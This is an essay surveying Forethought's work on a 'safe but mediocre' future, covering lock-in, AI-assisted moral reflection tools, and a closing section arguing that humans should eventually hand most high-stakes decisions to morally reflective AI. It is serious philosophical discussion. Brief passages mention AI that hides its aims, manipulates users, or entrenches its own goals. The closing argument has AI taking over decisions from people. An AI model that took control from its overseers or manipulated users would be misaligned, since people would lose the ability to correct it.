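# Collective moral reflection as a safeguard against a safe but mediocre AI future

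## What a safe but mediocre future would be, and how it could become permanent

Collective moral reflection means people examining their values together and being willing to change them in response to reasons, facts and experience. Several philosophers and AI researchers see it as a safeguard against a failure that could follow the arrival of superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. In this failure, humanity lives on in peace and plenty but settles too early on what to want, and so achieves only a small part of the value it could have. *Better Futures* (2025), a series by the Oxford moral philosopher William MacAskill, sets out this worry at length. The series comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

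In a century or two, everyone might be rich, healthy and more or less free to live as they please, with software doing nearly all the work. Some of this software would have experiences, and its owners would copy it, run it for a four-minute task, and delete it. Engineers would have built it to like its work, so it would never complain, and people would rarely wonder whether it could have had a better life, just as people now rarely wonder what a broiler chicken would have preferred. The nearby stars would belong to whichever firms got probes there first, and most would go unused. The citizens would sincerely say that things had gone very well, and compared with today they would be right. But they might still be living in a merely good future, one that is far better than the present but achieves only a small share of the value it could have.

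### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill describes humanity's prospects with two numbers. *Surviving* is the probability of getting through this century without a near-total loss of value, such as extinction or permanent disempowerment by AI. *Flourishing* is the expected value of the future if humanity does survive, as a share of the value of the best futures it could feasibly reach. Their product is the overall expected value of the future.

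To compare the two problems, MacAskill supposes that Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%, which means an 80% chance of a future worth 10% of the best one. Removing every threat to survival would raise that chance to 100%, an expected gain of 2% of the best future's value. Fixing Flourishing completely would leave the chance at 80% but make the future as good as the best one, an expected gain of 72%, or 36 times as much. If Surviving is 95% and Flourishing is 5%, fixing Flourishing gains 361 times as much.

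If S is the value for Surviving and F the value for Flourishing, fixing Surviving gains (1 − S) × F and fixing Flourishing gains S × (1 − F). The gain from fixing Flourishing is larger exactly when S is greater than F. So someone who gives humanity a 5% chance of surviving superintelligence and accepts MacAskill's 10% for Flourishing should instead find the larger gain in fixing Surviving. The calculation also measures only the size of each problem. MacAskill thinks Flourishing is probably harder to improve, which he calls the strongest argument against his view, and he concludes only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority.

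All of this depends on what it means for one future to be "10% as good" as another. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (August 2025), by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, defines this using a scale. It assigns 1 to a best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and 0 to extinction. Any other future has value p if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with probability p of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. A near-best future, or "eutopia", scores at least 0.9, and a mostly-great future at least 0.5.

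Valuing a pleasant future at 0.1 is startling on this definition, because it implies that a one-in-five chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, would be better than a guarantee of the pleasant one. In their shorter summary, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse grant that their own intuitions strongly favor a guaranteed utopia over a one-in-ten chance of the best feasible future. They also distinguish what one should hope for from what one may choose, since taking such a risk on other people's behalf could be very wrong. Still, they think the intuition about value is mistaken, and they spend the rest of the essay trying to show why.

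### No easy eutopia

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that since the agricultural revolution, most people have lived in societies with some mix of slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishment and rigid social hierarchy. Prevailing moral beliefs sustained these practices more than poverty did, and often even the victims did not see them as wrong. For the present day, they point to the tens of billions of farmed animals that live in misery each year, whose suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. Readers who care little about animals may see a different catastrophe. Opponents of abortion can point to more than 70 million abortions a year, cosmopolitans to closed borders and the millions of children dying of preventable diseases, and many religious believers to most of the world following the wrong faith.

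These outlooks cannot all be right, and the list does not prove that any of them is. But it does make it hard to dismiss a large, widely unnoticed moral error as far-fetched. An optimist can reply that wealth and technology will correct such errors without anyone intending it. Cheap meat grown without animals, for instance, could end factory farming even among people who never thought about animal welfare. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this might happen, so they test their claim on a future where abundance has already had these effects.

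In a future called the "common-sense utopia", a hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it. They are all very happy and free to do almost anything that does not harm others. They bargain instead of going to war. Nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings suffer very little. This future is better than the society with the four-minute workers, and at first it is hard to say what more anyone could want.

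The common-sense utopia might fall short because it is too small. It occupies one solar system, while about 10²² stars are within reach. If more flourishing lives make the world better, this society misses nearly all the value it could have created. It might also fall short in who comes to exist. On the total view in population ethics, which adds up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, the ideal might be a vast population with modest lives. That same population could have zero or negative value on a critical-level view, where a life adds value only if its wellbeing is above some threshold.

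Philosophers also disagree about what makes a life go well, but at present the disagreement has little practical effect. Money, schooling and medicine help people whether wellbeing consists in pleasant experience, satisfied preferences, or goods such as friendship and knowledge. An advanced civilisation could design beings to order, and the theories would then favour creating very different ones. A galaxy of minds in uniform bliss might be close to ideal if experience is all that counts, but nearly worthless if autonomy and friendship matter. A society cannot avoid the risk by choosing a middle option, because on many of these questions each option looks like a disaster from some reasonable point of view.

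The inhabitants of such a future might not notice what was wrong with it. Much past moral progress came about because the people who were suffering organised, struck and argued. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, observes that this does not work for beings who cannot speak up. Humans kill some 200 million chickens a day, and chickens cannot protest. Designers could make digital minds that enjoy their servitude, and people who never come to exist cannot complain about it. Andreas Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, suggests that humanity's record with animals is a bad sign for digital minds, which people would likewise see primarily as tools. Citizens who can edit their own preferences, or their children's, could also make themselves content with almost anything.

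### Value as a product of factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a simple model of how one flaw could spoil much of the future's value. In it, that value is the product of several factors, each between zero and one. The factors might include how society treats digital minds, its population ethics, and how it uses space. Their summary lists a dozen questions besides population ethics, including discount rates, equality, and how to trade happiness against suffering.

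If the value of a future is the product of ten factors and each scores 0.9, the average is 0.9 but the future is worth only 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, well short of mostly great. For the product to reach 0.5, every factor must score about 0.93. If nine factors are perfect and one scores 0.1, the average is still 0.91, but the future is worth only 0.1, and only improving the tenth factor can raise it.

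Moorhouse and MacAskill also try the model with random scores. If each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and one, independently of the rest, the expected value with N factors is 1/2ᴺ, or about 0.03 with five factors. In the five-factor case, a future at the 75th percentile scores only 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. If 0.48 is taken as the best feasible score, between 1% and 2% of futures reach at least half of it.

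This worry depends almost entirely on multiplying the factors, and the case for multiplying them is mostly by analogy. Total utilitarianism does roughly multiply them, since it gives little value to a huge population of the wrong kind of being. Individual lives can work this way too. Someone with good work, friends and money who is in constant pain may have a life much closer to average than to excellent. But if the factors were added with equal weights, ten scores of 0.9 would make a future worth 0.9, and there would be little to worry about.

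The expected value also depends on whether the factors are independent. If the five random scores always rose and fell together, it would be 1/6 instead of 1/32, even though each factor's average would be the same. This is one reason to be interested in reflection in particular, since a society that reasons well about one moral question may reason well about the others.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on the summary by MacAskill and Moorhouse, raised a different objection. If the future is so fragile, fixing one factor leaves many others wrong, and the result is still an extreme failure. Going from a ten-billionth of the optimum to a billionth is a tenfold improvement but hardly worth having. Shulman concluded that the worlds to care about are those where things tend to go right anyway, but some catastrophe, such as a whimsical permanent dictatorship, might prevent it. MacAskill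 replied that the objection holds if there are a hundred factors but may not if there are five, and that some efforts could improve all the factors at once. This seems a fair answer, though it means the argument for acting works best when the future is only moderately fragile.

The model also can't represent futures worse than extinction, because numbers between zero and one never multiply to less than zero. A civilisation might carry wild animals to thousands of planets where most of them starve, or punish digital minds for subjective centuries, and either future would still score slightly above zero. This matters in practice because a step that extends humanity's power, such as faster settlement of space, makes a bad future worse as readily as it makes a good one better. The fix is not obvious, because if factors could be negative, two grave wrongs would multiply to a positive score.

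In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a reader asked Moorhouse about the series' assumption that the future is positive by default. Moorhouse replied that negative futures are not unlikely in absolute terms and should not be ignored, and that the essays left them out to stay focused. MacAskill's draft estimate is that bads such as suffering deserve perhaps four to ten times the weight of goods, but he expects future people to create bads less often than they miss chances to create goods. If he is wrong about that, preventing bads matters more than making good futures better.

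### How narrow the target is

In the other half of the case, Moorhouse and MacAskill go through types of moral view and consider what share of possible futures would count as mostly great under each. They call a view "fussy" if that share is very small and "easygoing" if it is large.

Total utilitarianism is fussy because, on this view, value grows in proportion to the resources that go into good lives. A mostly-great future therefore has to use most of the reachable universe for something close to the best possible purpose. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value.

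Putting a ceiling on value might avoid this problem. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which probably contains a great many other civilisations, humanity's contribution covers only a tiny part of the value curve. The curve is nearly straight over that part, so the view behaves like total utilitarianism. A low ceiling on the difference that humanity makes works better, because the common-sense utopia might come close to it. But the result still depends on how the view combines good and bad. If each has its own ceiling, a civilisation of 10²² stars that devotes even one star's worth of resources to misery falls short of a mostly great future.

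The easygoing option is to subtract bad from good first and apply the ceiling to what is left. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that a small addition could then change a future's value by an absurdly large amount. If a million galaxies of misery were exactly offset by galaxies of joy, the total would be zero, and adding one happy solar system would make the future mostly great.

That result is strange, but so are many others in this area. In March 2025, in the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, a written debate hosted by Toby Tremlett, MacAskill considered a gamble with a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a common-sense utopia twenty times the ordinary size. Preferring that gamble to a guaranteed common-sense utopia of ordinary size seemed problematic to him, but he called the whole area a mess and had no positive view to offer. *No Easy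 Eutopia* also gives an example in which someone divides their belief equally among one unbounded view and two bounded views. The simplest way of averaging them gives the common-sense utopia a value of 0.533, just above the threshold for a mostly great future. The essay argues that better ways of averaging give the unbounded view more weight. So whether the target is narrow depends partly on how to compare value across moral theories, which philosophers have not settled.

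People can also aim at a narrow target. Very few arrangements of metal will fly, yet aeroplanes are common because people design them to fly. Future people might look for the best outcome and come to agree on it, or those who care about it might bargain with those who do not. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at under 1% of what it could be. Arguments like these led him to raise his estimate to nearly 10%, and *Convergence and Compromise* reports that he lowered it to between 5% and 10% after further analysis. These figures are one philosopher's considered judgement and are not derived from a dataset, and a tenfold revision in three years suggests they are not firm. Moorhouse points out that the joy and freedom in such a future would still be entirely real, so a low figure does not make it bleak.

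### How an early choice could last

A mediocre future would matter much less if later generations could fix it. The fear is lock-in, an event or arrangement after which some feature of society is very hard to change. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes still differ, to fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of that fall to causes other than extinction or AI takeover. Forethought's shorter piece *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists possible causes of lock-in: institutions enforced by advanced AI, a global concentration of power, the settlement of space, the first immortal beings, the design of new kinds of being, and lasting self-modification.

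Of the ways such a future could become permanent, enforcement by AI is the easiest to picture. Laws now lose their original force over time because people enforce them. Judges retire, soldiers refuse orders, and new generations reinterpret the text. A government with advanced AI could have AI systems interpret and enforce its constitution, using a full record of what the drafters meant. Engineers could copy those systems exactly and check each copy against the original, so the enforcers would have the same aims five hundred years later. If technology could also keep a ruler alive indefinitely, that ruler would not need a successor.

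Space settlement could lock in an early division of resources. If star systems are easier to defend than to attack, whoever arrives first keeps what they take, and the early waves of settlement divide up nearly everything humanity will ever reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that AI-driven industrial growth could start this process within years or decades. A first come, first served rule would favour those most willing to grab resources. Dividing the galaxies equally among everyone then alive would avoid the race, but many people would have no use for their share, and some would use it badly.

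A decision about the legal status of digital minds could become permanent whether it makes them property or gives them votes. If they are property, their owners will have a large financial interest in keeping them so, and the minds themselves may not want to object. If they can vote, they can soon become the majority because they multiply far faster than humans, and human voters could then no longer reverse the decision. Someone who thinks human values are distinctively important might see that outcome as the loss of almost everything of value.

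Any of these arrangements could start out temporary and become permanent later. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which a short period of entrenchment leads to a longer one. A world government that could at first hold power for only a decade might use that time to acquire the technology to hold it for a century, and then use the century to make its position unassailable.

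At the symposium Tremlett hosted, MacAskill said that lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely, though he added that much depends on what counts as lock-in. He also argued that extinction is permanent, whereas values and institutions drift, so improvements to them may not last unless something locks them in. MacAskill answered that early choices can matter indirectly, because a decision now on digital rights or space governance can shape the later event that locks in the outcome. But trying to influence a lasting rule is worthwhile only if people can tell, at the time, which version of it is better.

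One proposal is the long reflection, a safe period in which humanity would work out what is valuable before taking irreversible steps. It would begin once the risk of extinction and similar catastrophes was very low, and end when humanity set about realising its potential. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* collects suggestions for its length. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed centuries or more, Hilary Greaves and colleagues perhaps tens of thousands of years, the writer Wei Dai thousands or millions, and MacAskill perhaps a million. MacAskill now treats it as one possible form of viatopia, his word for an intermediate society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. The entry also records a criticism from Felix Stocker and the economist Robin Hanson. They argue that to make the world that safe, humanity would almost certainly have to take large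 and irreversible decisions about global government, space and the enhancement of human minds, which the long reflection was supposed to come before.

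## The case that AI-assisted deliberation is a main way to a much better future

If Stocker and Hanson are right, humanity will make some large, irreversible decisions before it has worked out what is valuable, so it matters a great deal how well people decide in the meantime. MacAskill and Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who has also written for Forethought, both argue that better decision-making is among the best routes to a great future, and both expect AI to help. Their combined case has six steps.

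1. To get anywhere near the best feasible future, humanity has to make many decisions correctly.
2. These decisions are very unlikely all to come out right by chance.
3. So if a great future does come about, some decision-making process almost certainly steered humanity there by getting things right systematically.
4. A good enough process would preserve and improve itself, so helping to establish one could have very lasting effects.
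5. AI can help people learn what is true, examine their values and reach agreements, and deliberate effort can bring the most useful tools sooner.
6. People will make some of the most consequential choices during the transition to superintelligence, so they need these tools by then.

The first four steps do not mention AI, so someone could accept them and still doubt that software will help. They also don't specify what kind of decision-making process is needed. Defenders of piecemeal reform would rather trust the process that elections, markets and lawsuits together make up.

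### Good reflective governance

Cotton-Barratt made the argument in the first four steps under the name "beyond Maxipok". Maxipok is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, which in practice means minimising the risk of existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt accepts that avoiding catastrophe is necessary for a great future but denies that it is enough.

The argument starts from a rough picture of how good possible futures are. A reasonable share are "non-futures" worth almost nothing, such as human extinction. Another reasonable share are great futures, which are about equally good and far better than nearly all the others. A small share are hellish. Many others are fine or bad, but their value is small compared with that of the great and hellish ones. Very few futures have a middling fraction of a great future's value, and in most of those, different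 groups have divided up the reachable universe.

Great futures might form a cluster because one competent process could get many crucial decisions right. Suppose there are ten such decisions, each with an even chance of coming out right. About a quarter of worlds would get exactly five right, and only one in 1,024 would get all ten. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity sets up a competent process, and that such a process gets all ten right 80% of the time. Worlds with the process would then account for about 99% of the great futures, or 89% if the chance of setting it up were only 1%.

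These numbers are only illustrative, but step 3 depends on how often ordinary muddling through gets each decision right. If it does so 90% of the time, it gets all ten decisions right about 35% of the time, and the competent process accounts for only a fifth of great futures. So someone who thinks that most moral questions sort themselves out as societies grow richer has good reason to reject step 3, even if there are many such questions.

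Anyone who hopes to influence the far future also faces the problem that nobody can foresee it. Cotton-Barratt describes two limits. The planning horizon, usually less than twenty years ahead, is the point past which people can't usefully prepare for specific events. The foresight horizon, perhaps a thousand years ahead or much sooner, is the point past which nearly all prediction fails. Both could move closer if technological change accelerates. An action today has predictable effects beyond the foresight horizon only if it leads to a state of the world that lasts.

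Cotton-Barratt calls such states basins of attraction, a term from dynamical systems for regions that a system does not leave once it has entered. Extinction is the obvious example, and Maxipok is appealing because preventing extinction has a lasting effect even if the effects of most actions fade over time. But a good enough decision-making process may be another basin, because the people running it would want their successors to decide at least as well as they do, and would watch for traps. Cotton-Barratt calls this the basin of good reflective governance. A civilisation is in it when its ways of reflecting and its starting values are good enough that it will eventually reach something great. Unlike the long reflection, this need not be a separate period with an end. People might keep reflecting for as long as civilisation lasts, taking up new questions as they arise.

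Bad processes can last for the same reason. A dictator might reflect sincerely for centuries and still miss what is valuable. A superintelligent AI that cared only about making paperclips could also reflect carefully, and would make sure its successors cared only about paperclips too. Cotton-Barratt expects most such worlds to end up merely fine or bad, with no way out. Nobody knows what good reflection requires, so people who tried to set it up now could commit humanity to a flawed version. Cotton-Barratt worries more about leaving something out than about including too much, because good reflection can discard what it does not need. Still, a few ingredients might be "cancerous" and distort the rest.

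Cotton-Barratt thinks it is too early to aim for the basin within the planning horizon, and recommends changing the background conditions instead. Any of three changes would make a society more likely to enter the basin later: more concern for truth, cooperation, sincerity and acting morally; better technical tools for these things; or more people who have studied what good reflective governance would look like. This seems right, though a lot depends on how wide the basin is. Cotton-Barratt thinks it is not vanishingly narrow, but presents this as an intuition rather than the conclusion of an argument.

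AI may leave less time for this patient approach. In *The Choice Transition*, Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D (2024) observe that forces nobody chose, such as market dynamics and international tensions, still mostly shape the world. If major actors became good at steering the long-term future, they could stop any successor from emerging without their approval, so the shift to deliberate steering would probably be permanent. AI could cause this shift by improving foresight and coordination, or by concentrating power.

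A sequel to the Maxipok argument, *AI strategy given the need for good reflection*, lists the AI capabilities that would help most, including automated negotiation, help with identifying wise actions or making progress in philosophy, and AI truthful enough to act as a witness without leaking secrets. It ranks personal assistants last, partly because companies will pay for them anyway. The essay also argues for routes that make many people smarter and better at coordinating, because even if eight billion people cannot strike a grand bargain, a solution agreed on by 100,000 people is better than one agreed on by 100. It also considers training AI systems to pursue the good directly, which it describes as plausible but frightening because it might not fail gracefully.

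### A way station

MacAskill's *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) describes a society that could sustain the kind of process Cotton-Barratt presents as worth reaching. MacAskill compares humanity to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but can still see that a good education will keep options open. Humanity can likewise put itself in a better position before it knows what future to aim for.

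MacAskill borrows from the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that some "primary goods", such as health and freedom of thought, are worth having whatever else a person wants. A society might have primary goods too. MacAskill suggests material abundance, scientific and technological capability, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, the ability to gain from trade, and very low risk of catastrophe. All of these would be just as useful to a society with terrible aims, so MacAskill adds five conditions that help a society steer:

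- It keeps its options open, so that a wide variety of futures remain possible.
- Its people are able and motivated to reflect on their values.
- Its collective deliberations work in such a way that better arguments and ideas win out over time.
- Its decision-making processes help people to realise what they value as fully as possible.
- It is stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these structures.

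MacAskill calls the list provisional, and some of the conditions are in tension, because the last requires a kind of lock-in that the first says to avoid. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, an interview that Wiblin (2026) published for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill compared viatopia to the convention that wrote the US Constitution. The idea is to make a deliberative process durable while leaving its results open to experiment. This distinction is reasonable, but any process favours some results over others. For instance, if the constitution of a viatopia gave votes only to humans, it would largely settle what happens to digital minds.

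In the interview, MacAskill also explains why he would not leave reflection to a single wise ruler. He thinks any one person probably has the wrong moral view, even after reflecting, and that people who fight their way to total power tend to be worse than average. They would also be less likely to reflect well, since people usually improve their values by dealing with others who can push back. So distributing power widely is partly a way to improve people's thinking.

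MacAskill argues against aiming at a particular ideal, because earlier generations were confident about their utopias and most of these now look dystopian. In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, Cave (2026) also calls for humility but keeps the word "utopia", arguing that if artificial general intelligence is going to transform society, people must decide which transformations they want. The two positions may be close in practice, because it is hard to choose between conditions for steering society without some idea of where one might want it to go.

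### What people would build

MacAskill uses "deliberative AI" to mean applications that help people form accurate beliefs, examine their values and decide well. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) proposes four kinds of work on these applications.

One approach is to develop the applications sooner than companies otherwise would. Examples include AI for fact-checking, forecasting and diplomacy, coaches for major life decisions such as choosing a career, and strategic advisers for politicians. Another is to get people to use them, especially in government. Officials may adopt them more slowly than others because of privacy concerns, procurement rules, or a lack of time to learn which systems they can trust.

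An independent agency could also rate AI models by how they affect their users' beliefs and decisions. It would test whether a model is accurate, argues well, and can detect when it is making up an explanation of its own behaviour, and whether users understand an issue better after using it. A model would lose marks for statements that are true but misleading, which an ordinary accuracy test would miss.

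The remaining proposal is to pay for AI-written research on what MacAskill calls "macrostrategy", the biggest questions about humanity's long-run future, including philosophical ones. Donors could buy early access to the best models, and the computing power to run them, just as the models become good enough at this work. In Forethought's October 2026 podcast *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures*, MacAskill and Mia Taylor, a research fellow at Forethought, were still discussing how donors might spend money on AI labour during the transition. It is hard to know when the models are good enough, because developers can check a proof or a program but have no known correct answers against which to check work in population ethics. MacAskill suggests that people do the tedious work of producing high-quality data for judging conceptual reasoning, which might help models become good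 at it sooner.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) argued in *AI Tools for Existential Security* for speeding up the development of tools that improve understanding and coordination. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), a series that Cotton-Barratt led, describes about twenty such tools in five clusters.

| Cluster | What the tools would do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Collective epistemics | Make it easy to see which claims and speakers deserve trust | Flags on sentences that persuade but mislead; track records of public figures |
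| Angels on the shoulder | Help individuals make decisions that they still endorse later | Reflection coaches; quick briefings; warnings before a likely mistake |
| Strategic awareness | Give people a better view of current events and likely futures | Forecasts on demand; scenario planning |
| Coordination | Help groups find agreements | Automated negotiation; fast facilitation of large discussions |
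| Assurance and privacy | Let people verify promises without exposing secrets | Confidential monitoring of agreements; cheap arbitration |

Few of these tools address ethics directly. Most would help people know more and cooperate better, on the assumption that much bad policy comes from ignorance and failed coordination. That may well be true of wars that every side later regrets. The assumption is less clearly right for questions such as whether a happy digital servant has a good life, because people could agree on all the facts and still answer differently.

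One objection is that companies will build these tools anyway, and 80,000 Hours partly agrees in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*. But a technology can exist for years before anyone turns it into a widely used product. Researchers had shown by the mid-2000s that the mRNA technology behind some COVID-19 vaccines worked, yet the vaccines arrived only in late 2020, almost a year into the pandemic. A delay of even a few months could matter if superintelligence arrives in the meantime. And while traders will pay for better financial forecasts, there is much less money in sophisticated tools for reasoning about ethics.

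The profile also warns that some of these tools could make AI more dangerous. A system that forecasts well may also plan well, and a group with exclusive access to good forecasts and automated negotiators could use them to seize power. The profile therefore favours safer applications, such as fact-checking, and wide access to them. It concludes that perhaps a few hundred especially thoughtful and entrepreneurial people should work in the area for now, and acknowledges that Forethought's researchers are more optimistic.

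### Reflection scaffolding

The tool closest to moral reflection is an AI coach that Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) calls "reflection scaffolding". Suppose a civil servant has a job offer from an AI company in another city and is unsure whether to take it. When she sets up the coach, she chooses the kind of support she wants. She can give it her journal, calendar and voice notes, and can let it watch her expression on video. The software uses all this to build a psychological map of facts and guesses about her, which it encrypts and stores on her device.

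She does most of the talking. The software, whose processing is mostly hidden from her, adds a question or an observation when one seems likely to help, but doesn't tell her which job to take. It might point out that she has called the new job "sensible" three times, and ask whether she wants it or only thinks she should. If she insists that her present office would collapse without her, it might challenge that. She and the coach then agree on a small experiment, such as a day with the new team, and a date to discuss how it went. If she shows signs of a mental health crisis, the software refers her to expert help.

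Other tools in the same cluster would also help her. Before a meeting on the regulation of digital minds, a "deep briefing" could set out who has a stake in the decision, what happened in similar cases, and which uncertainties matter most. She could expand any part of it or rerun the analysis with different assumptions. A "guardian angel" running in the background could detect that she was about to send an angry email late at night and suggest waiting. Her news feed could favour what she still considered worthwhile several days after reading it, rather than what held her attention.

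Forethought thinks people could already build something moderately useful along these lines, and many people already use chatbots this way. It is less optimistic about who would adopt it, because people need to be somewhat open to change before they start examining themselves. Those who would gain most may therefore be the least likely to try. Forethought thinks this could matter especially for decision-makers in governments and AI companies, whose blind spots could affect everyone else.

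The coach is meant to help her make decisions she will later endorse. That is a good standard for choosing a job but a weak one for moral progress, because the contented citizens who run digital workers for four minutes and then delete them would endorse their decisions too. Forethought grants that people can endorse decisions that are bad for the world, but still leans towards thinking it better if people generally decide well by their own lights. This would be more reassuring if everyone affected by a decision had a coach and a say in it, but chickens and future people have neither.

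A coach that knows her this well could also manipulate her. Forethought calls similar tools that constrain or manipulate people's choices "fallen angels". The psychological profile that helps the software ask a good question would be just as useful to an advertiser or a political party. Local storage and encryption protect her from outsiders, but not from a company that profits from keeping her talking.

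### Why small improvements could add up

Even a modestly useful tool might do a great deal of good if the value of the future is the product of many factors and the tool improves all of them. Suppose there are ten factors, each at 0.80. The future is then worth 0.80¹⁰, or about 0.107. Perfecting one factor raises this to 0.134. Raising all ten to 0.85 raises it to 0.197, an increase of more than 80%. That is more than perfecting two factors would achieve, though less than perfecting three.

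The comparison is a little unfair, though, because ten improvements of 0.05 add up to 0.5, while perfecting one factor is an improvement of only 0.2. MacAskill points out that a fixed total improvement does more good spread across the factors than concentrated on one, but here the difference is tiny. Spreading 0.2 evenly over the ten factors gives 0.82¹⁰, or 0.137, against 0.134 for putting it all into one. So nearly all of the tool's advantage comes from the assumption that one piece of work can improve ten things at once. If it improves only five of them by 0.05, the result is 0.145, not much more than perfecting one.

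Spreading the improvement also works best only if the factors start out equal. Suppose nine score 0.95 and one scores 0.20, for a product of 0.126. Raising all ten by 0.05 makes the future worth 0.25, while putting the same total of 0.5 into the weakest factor makes it worth 0.44. If humanity has one enormous blind spot, people who work directly on it may do more good than people who build general tools. The tools would still be the better choice if nobody could tell which factor was weak, or if the tools exposed it. But people are likely to resist a tool most where it threatens their income or way of life, and exposing a severe blind spot may well do that.

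A tool could also make one factor worse. Suppose it raises nine factors from 0.80 to 0.85, but training has biased it towards treating digital minds as property. If the bias lowers the tenth factor below about 0.46, it cancels the whole gain. This is a large drop, but the companies that train AI advisers may also own the digital minds.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critical review of the series, doubts that AI is suited to this work at all. It objects that MacAskill and Moorhouse assume, without argument, that people who reach correct moral views do so by reflecting. On moral sense theory, people perceive right and wrong through something more like a sense. If that theory is true and AI lacks the sense, using AI to guide moral reflection could be a grave error. A defender could reply that coaches and briefings leave the final judgement to humans, who keep whatever moral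 sense they have. But this reply weakens as people defer more to the software.

If people use the same tools for every decision, the factors will tend to rise and fall together, which makes a very good future more likely. With five random factors, perfect correlation raises the chance that their product exceeds 0.5 from below 0.1% to about 13%. MacAskill draws the uncomfortable conclusion that it could be better for a single decision-maker to settle every important question, even one who does somewhat worse on each factor than many separate decision-makers would. He finds the argument intriguing but wants people to handle it with care, given the terrible record of centralised power.

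The same argument favours having everyone consult one AI model, and the same caution applies. A great many decisions would then go right or wrong together, depending on how well the model reasons. If it had a subtle flaw, there would be nobody who had taken different advice and could notice. The product model makes this gamble look better than it is, because it leaves out futures worse than extinction. If such futures are possible, as they are in Cotton-Barratt's picture, the case for several competing advisers with different training is stronger.

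### Relying on AI too little or too much

MacAskill concedes that AI may damage people's reasoning as well as improve it. During a rapid transition, new ideas could arrive faster than decision-makers can absorb them. Someone might develop extremely persuasive AI and gain power by using it first. AI could also produce impressive arguments for many claims, including false ones, until people no longer knew which systems to trust. Some of the new ideas may also be wrong but spread very easily.

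In a piece published by Forethought, MacAskill nonetheless guesses that society is more likely to rely on AI advice too little than too much. People may distrust it, institutions may be slow to change, and the usual delay in adopting a technology may last until after the most important decisions are made. Voting reform is a discouraging precedent. Researchers have spent decades developing methods that represent voters better than plurality voting, in which each voter names one candidate and the one with the most votes wins. Yet MacAskill knows of no major institution that has adopted these methods to a significant degree, apart from some use of instant-runoff voting, which experts do not rate highly either. People in power resist new voting methods because these change who holds power, and they could resist AI advisers too.

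This guess is hard to reconcile with what MacAskill told Wiblin in early 2026. Hundreds of millions of people were already consulting AI about therapy, politics and how to treat others, and MacAskill expected them to hand over more and more of their decisions. Both could be true if individuals rely heavily on AI while governments hold back. That would be a bad combination, because the public's moral views would come to depend on a few companies' products while the officials who decide about digital minds and space would lack good advice.

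How the advisers behave therefore matters as much as how many people use them. In the interview, MacAskill favoured AI with some prosocial tendencies, which would help users examine their values and consider the consequences for others without promoting a particular moral view. Wiblin replied that many people would find it creepy for software to weigh their requests against an agenda of improving the user, especially if its makers did not share their values. MacAskill's examples are mostly mild, such as a nudge that users would welcome on reflection. A neutral prompt is harder to define when someone asks about abortion or eating meat, since even the choice of considerations to raise can favour one side.

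MacAskill no longer expects reflection to take much calendar time, because superintelligence could do so much of the thinking. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, replies that AI can speed up learning but not "becoming", the slower process by which people change what they value. If so, a society could have excellent advice for years before its citizens were ready to act on it.

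## The case for handing moral decisions to AI systems that reflect

If people receive excellent moral advice and do not act on it, one response is to let the adviser decide. Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, defends roughly this in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), which he wrote as a visiting scholar at Forethought. He argues that people should eventually let AI make most high-stakes decisions, and that this AI should think carefully about ethics and change its values in response to good arguments. Someone who rejects the first claim could still accept the second, reasoning that if AI is going to end up in charge anyway, it should be AI of this kind.

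### What people would hand over

The proposal covers decisions such as how to divide up space, how to treat digital minds, and how to guard against technologies that could let a small group threaten a whole civilisation. In one version, humans keep the solar system and run it as they like, while AI decides what happens in the rest of the universe.

AI could gradually take over more and more decisions without anyone deciding to hand over power, much as each generation hands the world to the next. Legislators could also give the vote to digital minds, which would soon outnumber human voters. Or rival moral factions could agree to let AI settle their dispute because each is sure that a wise judge would side with it. Most of them would have to be wrong, so the agreement depends on their not finding this out before they make it.

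Bentham's Bulldog sets six conditions for handing over most critical decisions:

- Developers have strong evidence that the systems are not hiding other aims. This could come from good behaviour in important situations where the systems could have misbehaved, or from research into their inner workings.
- The systems really want to find out what is right, and philosophers judge them to be better at philosophy than the best humans.
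- They are willing to change their values and do not want to make their present ones permanent.
- They have stable preferences that change only for good reasons, which current models lack.
- They are intelligent enough for the decisions they are given, and vastly more intelligent than humans before they take over most of them.
- They have already made good decisions where less was at stake, for instance in running a company, and have spent a period advising humans on the big ones.

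It is unclear who would check these conditions if the hand-off happened gradually. He replies that even a slow process includes distinct decisions, such as whether to give AI control of the legal system. This reply works for courts and elections, but less well for the economy. If a firm replaces its managers with software one at a time, people may never stop to ask whether the software is wise.

### Why not leave humans in charge

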